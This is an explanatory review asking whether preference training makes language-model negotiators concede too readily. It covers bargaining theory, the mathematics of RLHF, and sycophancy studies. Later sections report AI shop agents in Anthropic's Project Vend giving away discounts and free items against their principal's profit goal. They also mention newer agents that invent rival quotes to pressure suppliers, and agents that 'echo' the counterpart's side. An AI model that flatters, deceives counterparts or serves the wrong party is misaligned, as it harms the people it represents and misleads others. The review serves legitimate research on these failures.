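# Does assistant training make AI models weak negotiators?

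## What the claim says and how a bargain is scored

An AI negotiator is a language model that bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other party, human or machine, is its counterpart. People use such agents to schedule meetings, compare offers and haggle over prices. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, describes someone who lets an agent dispute a medical bill or sell a bicycle as handing over authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome.

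Many researchers describe AI agents as soft bargainers that concede early, settle almost every time and sometimes accept a deal worse than no deal. A popular explanation is that this comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful, polite assistant, because a model trained to please people will also please whoever it is bargaining against. Other explanations include poor strategy, a poor grasp of what the counterpart wants, ideas of fairness that models pick up from human writing, and training that rewards closing deals. Telling these explanations apart requires a careful definition of bad bargaining.

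### Limits, surplus and deal rate

Each side of a price negotiation has a reservation price: the most a buyer will pay, or the least a seller will accept. It usually comes from the side's outside option, which is what it would do if the talks failed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get it on the open market for $2.00 and so will pay no more than that, while the seller can sell it there for $1.00 and so will take no less. Any price in between leaves both better off. Negotiation scholars call this interval the zone of possible agreement. Its width, $1.00 in this example, is the surplus that the two sides divide. A price of $1.50 divides it evenly. The Nash bargaining solution, the usual benchmark when both sides know both reservation prices, prescribes the same price in this case.

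*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses *b* for the buyer's limit, *s* for the seller's and *p* for the price. A deal gives the buyer *b* − *p* and the seller *p* − *s*, and no deal gives both zero. The seller's surplus share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), the buyer's is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), and the two add up to one. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, whether or not agreeing was a good idea. If *b* is below *s*, there is no zone of possible agreement, and the right outcome is no deal.

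Suppose an agent is selling an item that costs its principal 60, and the buyer values it at 100, which leaves a surplus of 40 to divide. One agent closes 98% of its deals and gets an average of 30% of the surplus, for an average price of 72. It earns 0.98 × 0.30 × 40, or about 11.8 per negotiation. A firmer agent closes only 80% of its deals but gets 60% of the surplus, for an average price of 84. It earns 0.80 × 0.60 × 40, or 19.2 per negotiation. Because the firmer agent makes 24 on each sale, it would match the softer one by closing 49% of its deals.

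So a high deal rate is weak evidence of good bargaining, and so is a high average price per deal. An agent that sold to one buyer in ten, at 95, would have the best average price of the three but earn 3.5 per negotiation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) cautions that its average deal price covers only successful negotiations and needs to be read together with the deal rate.

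The right deal rate also depends on the cases. Bergemann and colleagues draw the two limits at random, and a zone exists in about 65% of their negotiations. A 98% deal rate there would mean that at least a third of the deals hurt at least one side. Even where a zone exists, some lost deals are normal when neither side can see the other's limit. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no procedure that self-interested parties would join and answer honestly can guarantee every worthwhile trade.

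Scores also depend on the counterpart, which *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* identifies as a weakness of tests where another language model plays the other side. In the extreme case, a model bargains against itself. The two shares must add up to one, so its average share over both roles is exactly half, however easily it concedes. Self-play can therefore show that a model settles too often or breaks its limits, but not that it gets a poor price.

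### When conceding is the better policy

Delay often reduces what a deal is worth, which the discussion so far has ignored. The bargaining games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) include versions in which money loses 20% of its value every round. Suppose the seller from the example is playing such a game and the buyer offers 80, a gain of 20. If the seller expects to raise the price to 88 by holding out for two more rounds, the gain of 28 will be worth only 28 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 17.9, so taking 80 now is better. If money lost only 5% per round, the later gain would be worth 25.3, and holding out would be better.

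The alternating-offers model of the economist Ariel Rubinstein gives the exact share a rational player should accept. Two sides who know each other's limits take turns making offers for as long as they like, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to both by a fifth. Let *x* be the share that the side making an offer can keep. The other side could refuse, make the next offer itself and keep *x* then, which is worth 0.8*x* now, so it will accept 0.8*x* and nothing less. That gives *x* = 1 − 0.8*x*, or about 56%. Rational players in this model always agree in the first round. In the example, a seller who hears an opening bid of 78 should accept it immediately, although it leaves the buyer the larger part of the surplus.

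Private information delays agreement, but perhaps not by much. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, uses a theoretical benchmark in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever there is something to gain, and it scores results both with and without the cost of delay. Like delay, the risk that the counterpart leaves makes holding out less valuable. If a seller whose minimum price is 60 is offered 75 and would like 84, refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of getting 84 is above 15/24, or 62.5%.

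Whether a concession is a mistake depends on what holding out would have brought. A study that counts concessions without accounting for delay or the risk that talks break down measures a style of bargaining, but does not show that the style leaves the principal worse off.

### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

Tone is the most visible of them and the least informative. "Thank you so much for your interest, and I'm afraid 92 is my lowest price" is warm but concedes nothing. The system in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) separates tone from concessions completely, because a fixed rule computes every price and the language model only words the messages. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* came close to this separation with people, comparing friendly and tough negotiators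 while holding first offers constant and tracking concessions. Warmth may still cost a negotiator money if the counterpart reads it as weakness and pushes harder, but that is different from the negotiator being more willing to concede.

Agreement bias is a tendency to close a deal when walking away or holding out would give a better result. The cleanest demonstration is a human study, *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, in which people chose a personally disadvantageous option more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A", with nothing else changed. Models learn from text written by people, who have this bias, so finding it in a model does not by itself show that assistant training caused it.

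Accommodation means moving toward what the counterpart wants without getting something of value in return. It shows up most clearly when there are several terms to settle, because then a negotiator can give up something cheap for something dear. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, built two measures for this, which they apply to each new offer in a car sale with ten terms. The first adds up movement in the counterpart's favour:

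$$c = \sum_{f} \max(0,\; d_f \cdot \Delta_f)$$

Here *f* runs over the terms that the agent mentions when it reasons about the counterpart, *d* is +1 or −1 for the direction it believes the counterpart prefers, and Δ is the change in its own offer. The other measure averages movement on the agent's own *K* most important terms, where θ is the weight it puts on each:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sign}(\theta_k)\cdot \Delta_k$$

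A seller who offers faster delivery and asks for a higher price at the same time scores above zero on both *c* and *g*. If the seller offers faster delivery and asks for nothing, *c* is positive, *g* is zero or less, and the move is an accommodation. This test can't be used when the two sides bargain over price alone, because every step toward the buyer costs the seller money and the only return to look for is a matching step by the buyer.

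The most serious of the four failures for the principal is a deal worse than no deal, as when the seller with a cost of 60 accepts 55. Research on human negotiators calls this the agreement trap, which *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* defines as reaching a deal inferior to one's best alternative. Bergemann and colleagues treat it as the breach of a hard limit and formally assign it a utility of minus infinity, so no number of good deals can make up for it. They also note that it has two possible explanations. An agent that sells at 55 may have been too eager to agree, or it may have lost track of an instruction after eight rounds of talk, which has nothing to do with agreeableness.

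### From base model to assistant

The explanation concerns assistant training, which is one stage in a longer process. Developers begin with a base model, which they train only to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of how such a model responds. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large base model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and other fragments of web text.

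Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the form of a reply to a question by imitating example answers. Preference training follows. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare answers, and the developers train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and scores the first model's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the compared pairs directly, without a scoring model. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and says it produces the warm, engaging manner that users now expect. Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code.

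Not every model goes through the same training stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work and go straight from an instruction-following model to reinforcement learning. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a model that went through every stage, and they published a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each major one. Such releases matter here because testing whether later training causes a behaviour requires the base model for comparison. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point about a different behaviour, and notes that commercial models behind an interface come with no base model to compare.

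### The causal claim

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, makes the case most directly. It argues that instruction tuning and RLHF aim to make models helpful in cooperative dialogue, and that when interests conflict, the same habits can appear as premature disclosure, excessive accommodation and a preference for agreement. After its model Claude ran a small office shop, Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant may have made the model too willing to grant requests such as discounts. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) call agreeableness from RLHF a possible explanation, separate from faulty reasoning, but say their experiments do not test it.

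Bergemann and colleagues also see a mismatch between training and bargaining, but they attribute it to "pre-training objectives", which they say reward fluency and agreeableness. That description fits preference training much better, since pre-training rewards predicting text whether or not it is agreeable. The error is minor in a paper about something else, but it shows how imprecise the literature is about which training stage is responsible.

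The claim is that a model that skipped preference training would concede less than a copy that had it, if the two were otherwise trained identically, given the same instructions and set against the same counterpart. Whether it would also earn more for its principal is a separate question, which depends on how many deals it loses and how much delay reduces a deal's value.

The fairest test of the claim compares a model's checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning with the next one, after preference training. Showing that a chat model bargains badly is not enough, because the same model might have bargained just as badly before preference training. Showing that a raw base model closes fewer deals is not enough either, because it may lose deals by drifting into unrelated web text rather than by being firm. Even the fairest test misses any softness learned during supervised fine-tuning, where the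 example answers are polite and obliging and a model could learn to give way by imitating them. The claim can also mean either that preference training is one of several causes of the softness or that it accounts for most of it, and evidence for the weaker version is often presented as if it proved the stronger one.

### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative to assistant training as an explanation is weak strategic reasoning. To bargain well, a negotiator has to open ambitiously, concede at a sensible pace and judge when to walk away, while keeping a consistent strategy over many rounds. A model may be bad at this. Its early concessions would then be mistakes, and a more capable model should make fewer of them.

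The agent may also lack a counterpart model, meaning a picture of what the other side wants and how far it will go, or it may have one and not use it. Cosentino and colleagues stress this difference. If the agent lacks the model, supplying that information should improve its results, and bargaining theory predicts a large improvement. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite results in which a party that knows the other's limit, while its own stays hidden, captures most of the surplus. If the agent can't use the information, supplying it will help little.

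Fairness norms would produce a different pattern. Human writing contains many even splits, and a model could learn to favor them. In the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) treats the equal split as the social norm, with a psychological penalty for giving less. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reports from a large dataset that people accept equal-split offers more often and faster than slightly unequal ones. In the running example, a model that had absorbed this norm would come down from 95 to 80 with little resistance, but it should also resist 70. A surplus share of 30% is therefore hard to explain by fairness. However, an agent that cannot see the buyer's limit may instead split the difference between the two opening offers, a habit any buyer can exploit by opening low. If those offers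 are 90 and 62, the agent will sell at 76, a share of 40%.

The last rival explanation is a reward for closing deals. Developers who train agents on tasks usually reward completion, and a negotiation that ends without a deal can look like an incomplete task. This would still be an effect of assistant training in the broad sense, but it wouldn't come from human preferences for polite answers. Tests can also push agents toward agreement. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the exercises that researchers use to study deadlock between human negotiators and concluded that they bias people toward agreement. An AI agent instructed to reach a deal is under similar pressure from the start.

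The explanations differ in what they predict when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Model before preference training | Tough instructions | Stronger model | More information on the counterpart | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Concedes less | Firmer and more profitable, since the skill is there | No gain unless preference training changes too | Little gain; the agent may use it to please | A reward for profit removes the habit quickly |
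| Weak strategic reasoning | No better, probably worse | Tougher words, more lost deals, little extra profit | Clear gain | Little gain | Slow gain with practice, tied to the kind of bargain practised |
| Counterpart model missing or unused | No better | More lost deals, as the agent cannot tell when to stop | Gain | Large gain if missing, little if unused | Gain if the training teaches the agent to predict the counterpart and act on it |
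| Fairness norms from human text | Same pull toward even splits | Selfish instructions shift the split | No clear change | Splits closer to the true midpoint | A reward for profit shifts the split |
| Rewards for closing deals | Just as soft if it had the same task training | Helps if the instructions allow walking away | No gain, or a loss if it had more such training | Little change | Rewarding justified walk-aways helps |

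Of the comparisons in the columns, only the one before and after preference training tests the causal claim directly, and it can't be made with commercial models. Retraining for profit should help under nearly every explanation, so an improvement there is little evidence of where the problem came from. Comparing stronger models with weaker ones doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because a newer model usually has more skill as well as different preference training.

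## Theory: how training on human preferences could favour agreement

In preference training, raters compare answers to general requests, so if the training makes a model a soft negotiator, it does so as a side effect. The model would first have to learn from the comparisons that agreeing earns reward, and then keep agreeing when it negotiates with someone it is not supposed to please. The mathematics of the first step is well understood, although newer data suggest that raters prefer agreement only weakly and inconsistently. The second step is mostly conjecture.

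### From raters' choices to a changed model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the mathematics of RLHF. The scoring model, usually called the reward model, gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), on the assumption that raters prefer one answer to another with probability

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)}}$$

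Two answers with equal scores split the raters evenly. An answer that scores 1 higher than its rival wins about 73% of the time.

The developers then adjust the model, which at this stage they call the policy, so that its answers score well. Without any restraint the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. The developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model they started with, which is normally the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a constant β. For a given prompt, the policy that best balances reward against this charge is

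$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π₀(*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *x*, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. A small β means a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose a buyer offers 78 and the agent can accept or refuse. The starting model accepts half the time, the score for accepting is 1 higher than the score for refusing, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of accepting by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, so the probability of accepting rises from 0.5 to 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88. If the same shift applied in every round, the chance of refusing in three straight rounds would fall from one in eight to about one in 600.

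The same reward advantage has very different effects depending on β and on where the model starts:

| Starting acceptance | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as accepting the offer, and 0 if it does not. The change in how often the behaviour occurs is

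$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g(x),\, e^{r(x)/\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* is the average of the exponential weight under the starting model. In the example the covariance is 1.60 and *Z* is 4.19, which gives the increase of 0.38. Training therefore makes acceptance more common exactly when the accepting answers that the starting model would write tend to carry more of this weight than the refusing ones.

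The theorem allows more exceptions than the simple example suggests. Training hardly changes a model that is already sure what to do. Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, a few strong preferences for the disagreeing answer can outweigh many mild preferences for the agreeing one. Under strong optimization, a few very high-scoring answers can determine whether the model becomes more or less agreeable, so training could make the agent firmer if raters loved one kind of gracious, well-argued refusal.

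### Preference collapse

The formula also implies that a trained model can favour one answer more strongly than its raters do. Suppose 70% of raters prefer accepting and β is 1. If the starting model already accepts 80% of the time, the trained model will accept about 90% of the time. It matches the raters' 70% only if it starts at exactly 50%. In the extreme case, a starting model that always gives the same one of two answers will keep giving it, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, because the minority preference virtually disappears. It happens even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

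They found the conditions for it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they drew two answers to the same prompt, the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were split much more evenly between the two. They suspect answer length is the cause, since the probability of a text is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer.

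Collapse can explain why agents make the same choice almost every time, but not why they choose to settle, since a starting model that nearly always refused would collapse into refusing. The experiments also compare single texts, whereas a model can word "accept" or "refuse" in thousands of ways. One wording can be far more probable than another even when the total probabilities of accepting and refusing are nearly equal.

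### Do raters favour agreement?

The premise that human preferences favour agreement comes largely from research on sycophancy. Albayaydh and Zhao, for instance, suggest sycophancy as a possible cause of premature concessions, relying on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). That study used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

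Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They compared its scores for answers that convincingly endorsed a user's misconception and answers that corrected it. The model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the endorsement usually scored lower, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. A negotiator who says "No, 92" is giving something like a bare correction. A model trained on such scores might learn to explain its refusals at length without giving up any money.

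The closest thing to haggling in the study was a test in which the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The study did not test whether the model would also give way to "Is that really your best price?", though it might. Claude 1.3 is also several generations old.

Newer work finds a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic data. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments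 from annotators in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three sets.

Much of the gap came from cases in which the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, though the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels without training models on them, so their results measure the pressure towards agreement but not its effect on a model. They also point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right could still learn that agreement in general is rewarded.

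Shapira and colleagues studied the next step, reward models. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised fine-tuned version.

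So the direction of the pressure depends on the prompt, and none of these studies scored replies to an offer. Researchers could easily test such replies by writing 64 acceptances and 64 refusals of the same offer of 78, matching them for length and politeness, and checking which group public reward models score higher. Until someone does this, the reward advantage of 1 in the worked example is only an assumption.

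AI raters could also push models towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a grader that either emphasized a value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards its opposite. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing, but the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

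### Pleasing the wrong party

Even if raters always rewarded agreement, it would be agreement with the user. A negotiator's counterpart is not the user in the ordinary sense, so the theory holds only if the model treats the counterpart as the user.

The chat format could lead a model to please the counterpart instead of its principal, the party it negotiates for. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages with role labels, usually "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person it is talking to and "assistant" for its own replies. In preference training, raters often judge the assistant's answers from the user's side. The crowdworkers behind the Anthropic data, for example, chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. This causes no conflict in everyday use, because the user is also the principal. But a developer who builds a negotiating agent may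 put the principal's instructions in the system message and enter the counterpart's offers as user messages. A model that habitually pleases whoever writes the user messages would then please the counterpart at the principal's expense.

This version of the theory predicts that a model will bargain harder when it writes replies for a seller than when it negotiates with the buyer directly. A seller who pastes the buyer's offer into a chat and asks for a reply is the user, so pleasing the user means bargaining firmly. The model would still be sycophantic, but toward the seller, for example by assuring them that an unrealistic asking price is reasonable.

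In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) designed their experiment partly to minimize possible influences of RLHF. Their agents played landlord and tenant and had up to ten rounds to agree on terms such as the rent, with a payoff of zero for both if they failed. The program running the experiment took the user's role, showed each agent a transcript of the negotiation so far and asked for the next message, so the agent never dealt directly with a "human" on the other side. The RLHF influence the researchers named was honesty, which can hurt a negotiator, rather than agreeableness. They also had a practical reason for using transcripts, since a direct dialogue requires three roles and some providers offered only two.

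They tried both formats with GPT-3.5, which reached agreement 44% of the time with transcripts and 49% when the counterpart's messages appeared in the user's place. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the evidence is weak. The standard error of GPT-3.5's agreement rate in the main experiments was about 5 points, as large as the difference. GPT-3.5 was also negotiating against itself, so the test cannot show whether an agent gets a worse price. And because both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, a higher agreement rate meant better results for both. Showing the number of the current round in the prompt had a much larger effect on GPT-4, raising its agreement rate by almost 50%. Without it, GPT-4 would get within $100 of a deal on rent and then move slowly toward the middle until time ran out.

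Other evidence on the format is more indirect. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, base models still predicted human choices better than their aligned versions when both received the same plain or chat format, which suggests that the difference lies in the trained weights and not just in the role labels. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked models whether an argument would change someone's mind. Models were more accommodating when they played that person than when they judged the exchange as outside observers. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that models sided with the narrator of an ambiguous social situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The last two studies varied the point of view but not the role labels, and neither involved money.

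A proper test would hold the model, the instructions and the offers constant and vary only whether the counterpart's words appear in a user message, are quoted by the principal, or are returned by a software tool. It would also need a fixed counterpart, so that the agent's share of the surplus could change.

### When agents lose track of their side

A different kind of confusion between parties does occur in practice. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play customers and sellers in car sales, hotel bookings and supply contracts. Sometimes an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner. In one conversation, a customer's agent behaved like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting, and the problem typically appeared after seven or more turns. About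 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed transaction, so a count of closed deals would not have revealed the problem.

Customer agents took on the other side's role, a failure called echoing, more often than seller agents did. The researchers suggest that training data may emphasize the business side of conversations, which would make sense for models that spend most of their training as helpful service providers. They also raise the possibility that training for human users causes over-accommodation, but they did not test any base models. Llama 3.1 models, which have also been through assistant training, echoed at rates of only about 9% to 12%, so assistant training does not produce echoing to the same degree in every model. Echoing is also a stranger failure than conceding too early, and an agent can do either without the other.

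### Objections to the argument

Agreeing with an opinion is different from giving up money. When a model tells a user that a bad poem is good, it breaks no instruction, and nobody in the conversation immediately loses anything. A seller's agent that accepts 65 when it could have had 85 is working against an explicit goal. Preference training also rewards following instructions, which discourages such concessions. The sycophancy findings apply to negotiation only if the model has learned something as broad as "avoid disappointing the person I am talking to". If it has learned something narrower, such as endorsing users' beliefs, it could agree with the buyer's opinions without lowering its price.

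The developer can also tell the model whom it works for. Shekkizhar and colleagues instructed the agent that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue, which reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. One reason may be that the instruction sits at the start of the conversation, while the counterpart's latest message comes immediately before the agent's reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that descriptions of the user also had less effect from further away. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points when it came directly before the question, but by only 1.8 to 3.9 points when a long conversation separated the two. If instructions about the principal weaken in the same way, a negotiator would concede more readily as the talks go on, but this would not explain why agents concede in the first few rounds.

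Another objection is that models may already be soft before preference training begins. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the softness to pre-training. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy already present at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning and concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to it. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, and they argued that a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it. Preference training can therefore be partly responsible for softness it did not create. In the formula, this earlier softness is part of π₀. In the worked example, a starting model that accepts 90% of the time ends at about 99%, so preference training adds only about 9 points.

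Preference training is often not the last stage. The formula can be applied again, with the preference-trained model as the new starting point. In the example, its odds of accepting are 7.39 to 1. If the next stage uses mathematics problems and its reward is unrelated to accepting or refusing offers, those odds stay the same, at least in theory. If the new reward favours refusing by 1 and β is again 0.5, the odds return to even, which cancels the effect of preference training. A reward for closing deals would raise the odds above 7.39 to 1.

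Real training is messier than this because it also changes behaviour that the reward does not measure. The nearest evidence comes from reasoning models, which typically go through extensive reinforcement learning on tasks. In experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, these models echoed their partners in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Sycophancy now also varies widely between finished assistants. Among the 14 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a user profile ranged from 0.2% to 48%. A theory that preference training in general makes models soft negotiators has to account for those at the bottom of that range, and it would be useful to know whether they also bargain harder.

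## Case reports from shops run by AI models

In 2025 an AI agent running a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office gave away money to real customers, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful was one cause. Newer models behave quite differently in a simulated version of the business, and some invent rival quotes to push suppliers' prices down. These models also had assistant training, so that training alone can't be enough to make an agent a weak negotiator, but it is harder to say whether it contributed to the shop's losses.

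### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a shop for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers by email and talked with customers on Slack, the office chat service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

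The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius praised the remark and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

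The discounts are clear examples of accommodation, since the shop got nothing in return. The relapse fits a model that goes along with whoever wrote last, but poor memory would also explain it, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the agent's substantial problems.

The metal cubes are a less clear case. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal items too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching them. The shop's steepest loss came when it bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Selling below cost is worse than making no deal, but an agent can't tell that it is doing so if it hasn't checked its costs. Claudius may have answered before checking because it was eager to please, or it may just have been careless.

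Other mistakes don't fit the theory. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Saying yes would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85 before delivery costs, so neither a desire to please nor agreement bias explains the response. Claudius also raised a price because of high demand only once, and it kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Andon Labs later listed both giving goods away and turning down good deals among the first agent's mistakes. Claudius seems to have been a poor trader in general, and its generosity was only part of that.

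At this stage, Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of "scaffolding", meaning the prompts and tools around the model. It gave its speculation about helpfulness training as an example of this problem, and expected stronger prompts and structured reflection to help. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances. Developers train assistants to refuse such requests, but they learn little from ordinary chat about when to refuse a discount, so the same training could leave a model firm about harmful requests but too willing to give discounts.

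### Better tools and a new manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, without training either model to run a shop. It rewrote the instructions and gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing prices, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send payment links and collect the money before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial decisions. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

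After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up all the revenue from a sale. A shop that gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 would give up $300. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same amounts, it would give up $340. Anthropic doesn't report the dollar amounts, so the fall in discounts may overstate how much firmer the shop became.

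Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some of those customers may have deserved a refund, but Seymour Cash, which was built on the same underlying model as Claudius, was still a weak check on it. Anthropic concedes that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before responding to a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and longer, more realistic waits, which suggests that Claudius had offered some of the earlier bargains because it didn't know the costs. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, as one would expect if the model could bargain but wasn't inclined to. However, employees had also begun to tire of pressing for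 deals during this time.

The model, the tools, the instructions and the customers' behaviour all changed between the phases, and there was no clean break because Anthropic kept adjusting the setup. Separating the effects would have required running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, for similar customers. Project Vend had no such control condition, and no planned comparison of bargaining instructions like those in Project Deal and Project Swap. Even with such a control, Project Vend could not have isolated the effect of assistant training, because both models had already been trained as assistants.

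### The lapses that remained

An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. The engineer would buy the onions directly, and the two sides would settle any difference from the agreed price. If the price was at either end of the range, one side would owe the other $60. The shop would take on this risk for no fee, although Cash had banned prices with margins below 50%. The shop cancelled the plan only when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law prohibits such contracts.

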